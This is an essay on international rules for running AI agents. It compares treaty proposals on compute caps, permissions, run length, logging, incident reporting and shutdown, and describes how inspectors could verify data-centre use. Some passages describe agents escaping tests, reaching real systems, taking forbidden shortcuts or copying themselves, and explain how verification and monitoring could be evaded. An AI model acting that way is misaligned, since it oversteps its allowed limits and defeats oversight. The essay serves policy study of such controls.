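# International rules on how AI agents are run: permissions, run length, logging, incident reporting and shutdown

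## What a cap on pretraining leaves uncovered

An international agreement on AI can limit how large a model a developer trains or how people run the model afterwards. Most proposals deal with training. States would agree to cap the computing power used to train a model and check one another's data centres for breaches. Rules on running models would set what an AI system may do, how long it may work unattended, what record it must leave, which governments are told when something goes wrong, and who can switch it off.

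A large language model starts out as a network whose weights are random numbers. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch. This has usually been the largest stage, and it gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training comes next and changes how the model behaves and what it can do. The most important post-training method at present is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means running the trained model to get output, without changing the weights.

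An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to an outside program such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment service, then uses the result to choose its next call. An agent's permissions are the tools, accounts, networks and kinds of action that it is technically able and allowed to use, and they limit what it can affect. A run is one agent's work on one task, including any sub-agents it starts and any restart that continues the work.

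### Why limits began with pretraining

Regulators were drawn to pretraining because they could measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A pretraining cap limits the FLOP used in that one stage. Researchers had found that models improve predictably as training compute grows, so the number of operations could stand in for capability, which is much harder to measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that authorities can quantify compute, detect it and deny access to it, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such limits are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. Domestic law already used the same measure. The EU's AI Act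 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26.

Training is only part of what a model consumes, though. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes the lifetime compute of a model as a sum of three terms:

*C* = pretraining + post-training + deployment ≈ *ND* + post-training + *dNI*

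Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of times the model is used and *I* the number of tokens it generates each time. For a GPT-4-class model, he puts *N* at about 10^12, *D* at 10^13 and *I* at 10^3. At those values, deployment takes more compute than pretraining after about ten billion uses, and he believes that commercial frontier systems usually reach that number. A pretraining cap limits the *ND* term but not the other two.

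### How a model gains capability under the cap

Reinforcement learning used to take much less compute than pretraining. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A year later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) described a coding model that used more compute for post-training than for pretraining, after the company scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model.

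*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models, which raised its score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller model went from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Of the spending on the larger model, 43.8% went on having the model attempt tasks, 12.7% on grading and 43.5% on adjusting weights. More than half the cost of this training was therefore for running models, which is inference. This overlap makes it harder for a treaty inspector to tell training from inference by monitoring chips.

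A developer also doesn't need to do its own pretraining. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model pretrained by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI drew 18 months of gains from post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

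The evidence from Cursor and Xiaomi calls for caution because both companies are describing their own products, and much of it comes from coding, where it is unusually easy to tell a good attempt from a bad one. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, discusses an estimate by Ord that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference provides. Epoch AI thinks the estimate rests on little data. If it is roughly right, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer output, and the capability is available only when someone pays for the inference.

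That can happen in two ways. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can produce many answers from which a program or another model picks the best. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might then perform like one trained with 10^27. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives a more conservative estimate, in which 100 to 1,000 times more inference saves a factor of about 100 in training compute and most abilities then level off. In maths and coding, the gains continue, and 100,000 to a million times more inference saves a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On these figures, the model in Ord's example would need at least 100,000 times the usual inference, ten times what he assumes,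 to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, and it would do so only in maths and coding. In other work, it would level off at the performance of a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP, still a hundred times the compute used to train it.

The software around a model also adds to its capability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once it has tools and a lasting memory, and that the capability then comes from the software as much as from the weights. Composer 1.5, for example, summarizes its work whenever its context window fills up, then continues from the summary.

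Pistillo and Villalobos asked how a developer could exploit all this to stay under a legal threshold, and found four ways.

| Way past the threshold | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Training compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on general data | New general ability from about 15% of the original compute | Yes |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to teach a new one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Yes |
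| Model expansion | Adds untrained weights to a trained model and trains those | 20–76% less compute | Yes |
| Extra inference | Lets the finished model compute more per request | About 100 times less training compute for 100–1,000 times more inference | None |

The 15% figure comes from a published scaling law. Under that law, 14.4% more training lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest change distinguishable from noise. Composer 1.5's additional training far exceeded 15%.

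Better drafting could cover much of what the table lists. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, and its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before deployment in that count. A treaty could do the same and cap all training instead of pretraining alone. Model reuse would still be a problem, because a developer could train a large "incognito" teacher model, never release it, and sell only the small model that learned from it. No count of training compute would include extra inference, because it involves no further training.

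### The harm happens while the agent runs

The case for rules on how AI agents are run rests partly on capability and partly on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend.

According to Scher and colleagues, a model's behaviour emerges from an automated process that sets billions of weights, and nobody can tell from those weights what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers do not write its goals into it line by line. This unpredictability matters less in a chat, because a person reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. When an agent has a password and a network connection, its tool calls take effect as it makes them, without a person checking them first.

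Longer runs increase the risk of a seriously unwanted action. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of taking such an action at each tool call. Over *n* independent calls, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 1% over 100 calls, 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. Real calls are not independent, so the risk could be lower if the agent settles into safe routine work, or higher if it meets an obstacle and keeps trying ways around it until one works.

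OpenAI has reported roughly this problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that long-running models are persistent, which gives them "more opportunities to take unwanted actions", and that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss those actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of entire runs, and then restored access to a limited group. This is one company's account of one model, but the company had little reason to invent the problem.

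If that is how things go wrong, the harm is best caught during the run, because the run changes neither the model's weights nor its training compute. A pretraining cap takes effect months earlier. It may make the model less capable, and so less dangerous when it misbehaves, but it doesn't control whether the agent holds the password to a payment system. The argument doesn't require dramatic assumptions about a model's ultimate aims, since an agent can cause harm just by taking a forbidden shortcut to finish its task.

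### The case for a simpler rule

A sceptic can accept all of this and still prefer a compute cap, because states will have to verify compliance with whatever they sign, and chips are easier to check than how agents are run. On this view, states could lower the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP if it allows too much, and count post-training compute if excluding it creates a loophole.

Scher and colleagues take roughly this position. They want to stop dangerous models from being built, and warn that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference too, which "would require more invasive measures". Ansari's results give them some support. He rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. But he judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is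 the kind of state the other parties to a treaty are worried about.

The sceptic is right about checkability, which is a good reason to keep the cap but doesn't show that the cap is enough. For one thing, a ban on new training leaves existing models running, and the agreement Scher and colleagues propose deliberately permits continued use of current AI. They put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both models exceed the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download them.

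A tight cap also becomes less effective over time. The same paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The paper proposes restricting AI research as well, and checking this through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers, but the rule would then no longer be simple. It also says that methods which make much better use of inference or fine-tuning would put the agreement at serious risk.

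A broader cap could also count inference. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting extra inference into its training equivalent, so that a 10^24 FLOP model run at 1,000 times the normal inference per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Ord objects that thresholds were meant to identify dangerous models, while this one would depend on how a model is used, so the same weights could be legal in one use and illegal in another.

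A ceiling on the total inference in a data centre avoids that problem and would do some good, because scaled-up inference uses so much compute. Ord notes that at 100 times the compute per task, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. But a million translation requests can take the same number of operations as one long agent run inside a bank, so a ceiling would limit the amount of activity without restricting the kind. Inference is also easier than training to spread across sites, which makes the total harder to add up.

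### What counts as deployment

Here, "deployment" means any running of a trained model on real tasks or with access to real systems, including the developer's own internal use and tests that reach the internet. Rules that used the everyday meaning, release to customers, would start to apply too late.

It is unsettled whether existing law covers models used only inside a company. Ord reads the AI Act's threshold as requiring oversight only once a model is deployed, which would let a company greatly improve its best models internally without anyone outside knowing. Ansari cites legal work concluding that the Act does cover internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has properly worked out what the duties require while a model is running. A rule that applied only after public release would not have covered the 2026 incidents involving the model-hosting platform Hugging Face and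 the US health programme Medicare, in which agents being tested and agents working inside a company reached real systems.

Training can count as deployment under this definition. At each step of reinforcement learning, Xiaomi's developers had their model make about 25,000 attempts at tasks, some of them in cybersecurity. Such attempts are not deployment while the environment stays sealed, but they become deployment if an agent gets out onto the internet, whatever the developer calls them. The drawback of so broad a definition is that it extends the treaty into companies' laboratories, where firms and governments have the most to hide and the strongest reasons to refuse inspection.

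Five kinds of provision could apply to deployment in this sense:

- limits on the permissions that agents hold
- limits on how long agents run and how many run at once
- compulsory logs of what agents do
- incident reports from one government to another
- a tested capacity to shut down an agent, a model or a data centre within a stated time

Each of these rules might work well inside one country but be worth little as a promise to another, depending on who can check compliance. Some may allow verification, where a foreign government obtains its own evidence that the rule is being followed. Others depend on domestic enforcement, where a state's own regulators and courts check compliance and its treaty partners see at most the results. The rest rely on trust, where a treaty partner has only the other government's word and no good way to test it.

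## What proposed international agreements say about deployment

Researchers and campaigners, rather than governments, have written the most detailed proposals for an international agreement on AI, and most of these proposals start with training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and favoured a treaty with a compute threshold. Some proposals include rules on how people run AI agents, usually in a clause written for another purpose.

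### Free use of models that already exist

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the most anyone could keep together outside a declared and monitored facility, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP.

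The agreement sets a separate limit for models that predate it, whose further training must stay under 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, but think that states can stop anyone from modifying them heavily. Their definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so the limit addresses much of the post-training problem. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so a reinforcement learning budget like Xiaomi's $2.6 million would almost certainly exceed the limit.

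Article VII has inspectors check what the chips in declared facilities are doing, with the stated aim of catching prohibited activities such as large-scale training. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so chips connected this way can run a model but can't practically train one. Once inspectors know that a facility is only running existing models, they have little left to check, whatever the agents there are doing.

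Articles I to XII contain no rule on which tools an agent may use, how long it may run or what record it must leave. Article I forbids states to deploy artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This ban would not cover agents well below that level, though they could still do a great deal of damage.

The research restrictions might apply to agents indirectly. Article VIII covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, and its commentary extends the ban to algorithms used in inference. But the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. A company that wrote better software for running agents could therefore argue that its work isn't restricted, while a rival state could cite the commentary to argue that it is.

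Several other clauses resemble rules on deployment without quite being them:

- **Shutdown.** If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator must power the chips off. The draft also allows for hardware that would let the coalition's Executive Council disable them remotely. The power depends on a failure of verification, so an agent attacking a hospital from a properly monitored data centre would not trigger it.
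- **Records.** Operators declare the work their chips do, and inspectors can rerun some of it to see whether the declaration was true. This is a record of computation, and it need not show that an agent logged into a payment system.
- **Reports.** A state that discovers an illegal training run must report it to the coalition and halt it. States also share reports of accidental discoveries in restricted research. No article requires a government to warn others that an agent has escaped from a test.

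The United States and China would do most of the checking, through inspectors and their own intelligence services. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, which requires the suspected state to open the site within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, could block an inspection of itself.

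A follow-up post by MIRI adds one actual restriction on deployment, a ban on importing AI services developed in countries outside the agreement. The ban's purpose is mainly economic, since companies in those countries could otherwise skimp on safety and charge less than companies that had paid to comply. It would apply based on where a service was developed, regardless of what its agents were allowed to do.

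### Limits on how fast a system runs

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on the computation used to run AI systems as well as to train them. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a maximum of 10^27 FLOP of total computation behind any output of an AI system and 10^20 FLOP per second while it runs. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates* (2023), had already proposed a limit on how fast a neural network runs.

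*Appendix A* of Keep the Future Human explains how to count. For any output *O*, you trace back every computation that could have changed it. This includes the training of the model, the inference that produced *O*, and the inference behind any earlier AI output that fed into it. You stop tracing where a human made a significant change to the input. The sum is the output compute, *C*(*O*). The inference rate is then the extra compute between one output and the next, divided by the time between them:

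*r* = [*C*(*O*₂) − *C*(*O*₁)] / Δ*t*

For a system running steadily, *r* is roughly the speed of the chips it runs on. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a single system would need about 100,000 of them at full speed to reach the cap. An ordinary agent uses far less. If its model has 10^12 weights, Ord's round figure for the GPT-4 class, and performs about one operation per weight for each token, then at 100 tokens per second it uses 10^14 FLOP per second, a millionth of the cap. Agents that exchange messages count together, because one agent's output can change another's, but it would take about a million of these agents to reach the cap.

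The cap on total compute would limit how long a very fast system may run unattended, but it would have almost no effect on an ordinary agent. Each step depends on the steps before it, so *C* keeps growing until a person intervenes. If a model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, 9 × 10^26 would remain for inference. A system running at the maximum rate would use this up in 104 days, while the ordinary agent above would take about 285,000 years. Aguirre's appendices also describe the 10^27 figure as a limit on training alone, and on that reading there is no limit on the length of a run.

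Aguirre set out to stop a runaway superintelligence, but his method of counting could also serve a stricter rule. A state that set the total far lower would in effect require a human to step in at regular intervals. It would then have to define what counts as a "significant change", and an employee clicking "continue" without thought shouldn't qualify.

Aguirre also describes a more direct tool, metered inference. A chip performs a licensed amount of work, measured in time, operations or tokens, and then stops until an outside authority renews the licence. If the allowances are small enough, the authority can turn a model off by declining to renew. Metering would limit the length of a run and allow shutdown, but like a ceiling on total inference, it wouldn't restrict what kind of activity the model carries out. Aguirre presents metering as a hardware feature that regulators could use, and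 hasn't drafted a treaty clause requiring it.

Aguirre relies on the chips themselves to check compliance. Hardware would report computation totals first to the owner and later directly to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. The agency would need no access to models or data, which makes the scheme easier for governments to accept but also means the agency would learn nothing about what the AI agents had done.

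### Limits on autonomy and behaviour

A second part of Aguirre's plan bases its rules on what a system can do. The rules get stricter the more a system has of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out tasks of many steps or take complex actions with real consequences without significant human oversight.

| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
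|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One property | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two properties | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with a killswitch nobody can remove |
| Any system over the compute caps | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm stays below an agreed level. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality and OpenAI's o3 as an example of strong intelligence. A current agent that runs on a model better than either and works alone for hours would belong in the row for all three properties, so it would need the killswitch.

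Its developer would also face strict liability, meaning it would pay for harm even if it was not careless. A "passive" system is exempt only if it has very little ability to act without human control "even under modest modification". Few general models would qualify, because a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools.

Aguirre gives almost all of these demanding deployment rules to national authorities. He reserves international agreement for prohibited development, which can be defined precisely and where states can check compliance. Powerful general systems that would still be allowed involve "gray areas", in his words, and he leaves them mainly to institutions inside each country. He wants later agreements to bring safety standards to the international level, but he hasn't drafted them.

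ControlAI, a campaign group, comes closer to a rule on permissions. Under its condition of "no environmental breakout", an AI system must not be able to escape its designated environment. It also must not access outside systems or networks, even with its owner's authorisation, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe. A regulator could therefore forbid a company from giving an agent open internet access. But the rule's effect depends on the regulator's judgement, so two countries could adopt the same wording and still differ on whether agents may browse the web.

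The condition is part of a wider plan, *A Narrow Path*, in which countries first pass safety laws at home and then build international institutions to stop rivalry from undermining those laws. The plan depends on national regulators having "adequate independence from political decision-making". Such independence is a lot to expect in a one-party state, or in any state that thinks it is falling behind its rivals.

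ControlAI's conditions also say that AIs should not improve other AIs, which would rule out many uses of coding agents inside AI companies. ControlAI narrowed this condition to "found systems", which are discovered through mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. One reader pointed out that this definition still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

ControlAI also wants a national AI Safety Board with the power to order the shutdown of models and applications. Under *A Narrow Path*, a compute provider or developer "can be called upon to shutdown the model" in an emergency. Another reader of the plan objected that both might be slow to act because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested giving the regulator the switch and letting companies sue if it used the switch needlessly. That seems better to me than relying on a company to cut off its own revenue,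 but neither arrangement gives another government evidence that the switch works.

Scientists have stated the same idea more briefly as "red lines". In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

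A state could enforce the red line on self-replication by limiting agents' permissions. To copy itself, an agent needs access to its own weights, chips to run them on, and usually an account or money to get those chips. But the Beijing wording concerns what a system is *able* to do, which depends on the model as well as its permissions, and developers would have to test for it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives autonomous self-replication as an example of a capability that states might restrict directly, but warns that nobody has specified levels of capability in a way that would hold up against a developer trying to get around them.

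### Incidents as evidence for lifting the limits

Finke focuses on how an agreement should end. Finke surveyed eight international agreements or pairs of agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets out conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. Finke suggests a five-year compute cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the arrangement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

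Deployment of systems at least as powerful as today's would probably stay unrestricted throughout. Agents' record in ordinary use could therefore help governments decide whether to allow larger training runs. A series of serious incidents would be a reason not to relax the cap, while an absence of incidents would be a weak reason to relax it. Finke cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

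Finke points out two problems with this test. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents, and a clean record with today's models is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Finke still rates the test as highly verifiable, which I think is too generous. A government that wanted the cap lifted would have a strong reason to hide its own companies' accidents. The proposal needs to require states to report incidents to one another but doesn't, so a low count could simply mean that they are good at hiding them.

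### The proposals compared

In this table, "implied" means that a rule with another purpose would have some of the effect.

| Proposal | Permissions | Run length and number | Action logs | Incident reports between governments | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Articles I–XII | Absent | Absent | Absent; operators declare chip workloads | Stated for illegal training, absent for agents | Stated for chips |
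| Keep the Future Human, policy chapter and appendices | Implied by safety cases | Implied by compute caps and metering | Absent; chips report totals | Absent | Stated, under national rules |
| ControlAI, safety conditions and shutdown powers | Stated, at the regulator's discretion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated, under national rules |
| Beijing red line on self-replication | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
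| Finke | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied by the incident test | Absent |

The column for action logs has the fewest entries. This is a problem for the other four provisions, because without a log an investigator would struggle to tell which permissions an agent used, when its run began or what happened in an incident.

### Why the drafts leave deployment open

The proposals mostly rely on limiting training to keep dangerous models from being run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers a regime based on MIRI's draft, would permit inference on existing systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous". If dangerous models did exist, according to the paper, states would have to find and monitor even small clusters capable of running them. That might be prohibitively difficult, and never training such models would cost far less.

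I find this persuasive as a reason to act early, but it depends on the agreement coming before the dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues based their judgement of existing AI on what they saw in August 2025. They say controls on inference would also be needed if an AI could substantially automate AI development, but their draft gives no test for deciding when a model can do this.

The drafts also have a narrower purpose than the rules discussed here. They are meant to prevent human extinction, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers is a far less serious threat. A government worried about its banks and hospitals could still reasonably want rules on agents that MIRI would consider irrelevant to preventing extinction.

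Even if the agreement arrives in time, it will be difficult to check how existing AIs are being used. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. AI companies already monitor inference for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is, and they expect it to get harder as models improve.

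Leaving deployment open also makes it easier to persuade countries to join the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, members may keep using AI chips under supervision, while non-members lose access to new ones. Every restriction on agents would make membership less attractive.

The provisions therefore have to come from elsewhere, mostly from domestic law, proposals for it, or engineering. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators should require usage reports from data centres and approval before a model's release, with an international agency to harmonise and monitor their work. European law already includes a duty to report incidents. After its models caused the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI informed the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A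 company reporting to a regulator is still quite different from one government warning another.

Permissions, metering and killswitches are still at the stage of regulatory proposals or hardware designs, and none of the texts in the table makes them a duty that one state owes another. Anyone drafting such a duty would first have to define the terms. Article II of MIRI's draft defines twenty terms, including "training run", "post-training" and "covered chip cluster", but not "agent", "tool call" or "permission".

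## How states could check what runs in each other's data centres

Agents run on chips in data centres, so most of the evidence that a state is following a rule on agents would have to come from the centres' buildings, machines and staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could collect this evidence. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, that draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not gone through formal peer review.

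### Declared and undeclared use

In their scheme, the state under inspection (the host, for short) declares its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. Anything it leaves out is undeclared use. An inspector, who may work for a rival government or an international agency, then has to establish four things:

- The chips did the work that the host declared.
- That work followed the rules.
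- The declared data centres did no other large job on the side.
- The host has no large groups of chips that it kept off the list.

If all four are true, the host can't have broken the rules on a large scale. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, roughly what it takes to develop a frontier model or serve it to the public. A host that wants to cheat will fake whichever of the four is easiest, so even perfect checks on declared work achieve little if the host can hide a second data centre.

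The declarations would include model weights, training data and users' requests, which a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the declarations in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the inspector supplies and operates inside a space that the host guards. The host's data goes into the cluster, and the host controls what comes out, which might be a single "pass" or "fail".

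*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts the methods of checking into six layers. Each layer, if fully implemented, should be able to detect a large violation by itself, so a state that uses several has some protection if one fails.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code and data on the chip | Chips that run only approved system software | Features that can withstand a hostile state |
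| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have vetted | Taps for the fastest links, and a way to tell from the traffic what work the chips did |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, heat, electromagnetic signals | Meters that show signs of tampering | A reliable way to turn readings into a number of operations |
| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | Safe meetings and rewards | Evidence that loyal staff would talk |
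| Interviews | What staff give away under questioning | Access to staff and an agreed list of topics | Evidence that inspectors would spot a rehearsed lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever spying, intercepts and hacking turn up | A capable intelligence service | Findings that other countries can check |

### What a chip can attest

The most direct evidence of what a data centre is running comes from its chips. When a chip with secure boot starts up, it runs only system software that carries an approved signature. If the chip also holds a secret key that its owner can't read, it can use the key to produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running.

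Baker and colleagues propose that the approved software also sign a certificate for each job, recording which model produced which output from which input. A host might try to delete a certificate it wants to hide. To expose this, the chip could keep a count of certificates that only goes up, and the inspector would compare it with the number received. Signed logs of agents' actions would rely on the same technique.

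Some of the technology for these checks already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The tests used Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's data. But all three organisations wanted the tests to work. A host that wants to cheat owns the chips, can take them apart, and may have help from an intelligence agency.

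Chip security has a poor record even against attackers much weaker than states. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Operators can fix some flaws with a software update, but flaws in the silicon are permanent, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side would also have to trust chips that the other had designed or made.

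### Tapping the traffic between chips

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, since both governments can vet a simple device more easily than a cutting-edge chip. One such device, a network tap, copies data passing between machines, and the inspector compares the copies with what the declared work should have produced.

The amount of data is a serious obstacle to tapping the links inside a data centre. Links between AI chips carry around a terabyte per second, and links between servers around a tenth of that. Even the slower link would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a random sample. An agent's tool call may be only a few hundred bytes of text, and a small sample would probably miss it. Tapping the fastest links would also mean redesigning proprietary hardware, which manufacturers sometimes build into the same package as the chip.

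Even with good copies of the traffic, the inspector has to work out whether all of it came from the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Encryption makes it harder, because operators encrypt traffic to protect their model weights and a tap is useless unless the host shares the keys.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about a related design from MIRI's list of options. It puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

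### Running some of the work again

An inspector can also take a random sample of the declared requests, run the declared model on them in the trusted cluster, and check whether it gives the same answers. If the inspector samples a fraction *f* of all responses and *k* of them break a rule, the chance of picking at least one of those *k* is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Sampling one response in a thousand would almost certainly detect a practice that affected 10,000 responses, but would have only about a 10% chance of detecting one that affected 100.

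Checking a response may not reveal a violation. A harmful tool call will pass the re-run if the host recorded it truthfully, so someone still has to notice that it broke a rule. The host may also have rigged the program. Baker and colleagues describe code that switches to a safer model whenever a request concerns safety, and code that loads stored answers instead of computing them. They list tests that would catch the known tricks, but admit that hosts may invent new ones.

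For an agent, the inspector would replay the run one step at a time, giving the model all the input it had received up to that point and checking that it would have made the same tool call. The inspector can't regenerate some of that input, such as web pages and replies from other companies' servers, and has to take it from the host's records. A re-run can therefore show that the model would have written a payment request, but not that anyone sent the request or that the bank replied as recorded.

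The host also has to keep its users' requests long enough for an inspector to sample them. Storing them is cheap (Baker and colleagues roughly estimate about 0.01% of the cost of the inference), but some will contain medical records or state secrets. The host could delete the requests after a few days, or give the inspector only digital fingerprints of them from which to choose the sample.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a re-run. It lets the host prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) quotes a current proving time of about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another system would need 23 days of preparation plus 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

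### Identical requests, different answers

Re-running a request to check the output is difficult because a model doesn't always give the same answer, even when the operator switches off random choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many other requests they are handling. Occasionally the tiny difference in the total changes which token the model ranks highest, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

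One remedy is to remove the variation. Baker and colleagues find six sources of it and a fix for each. Two of the fixes are using whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order in which they're added, and re-running whole batches of requests together. They think exact repetition is feasible, though the host would have to change how it runs its models and might run them a little more slowly.

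Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, accepts the variation and measures it. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. These numbers come from a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can generate them again. The test then measures how far the host's token *h* fell short of the token *v* that the inspector's copy would have picked:

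δ = (score of *v* + *T* × noise of *v*) − (score of *h* + *T* × noise of *h*)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the scores are nearly equal, so it produces small values of δ, while a different model or a tampered program produces larger ones. The inspector averages δ over many tokens.

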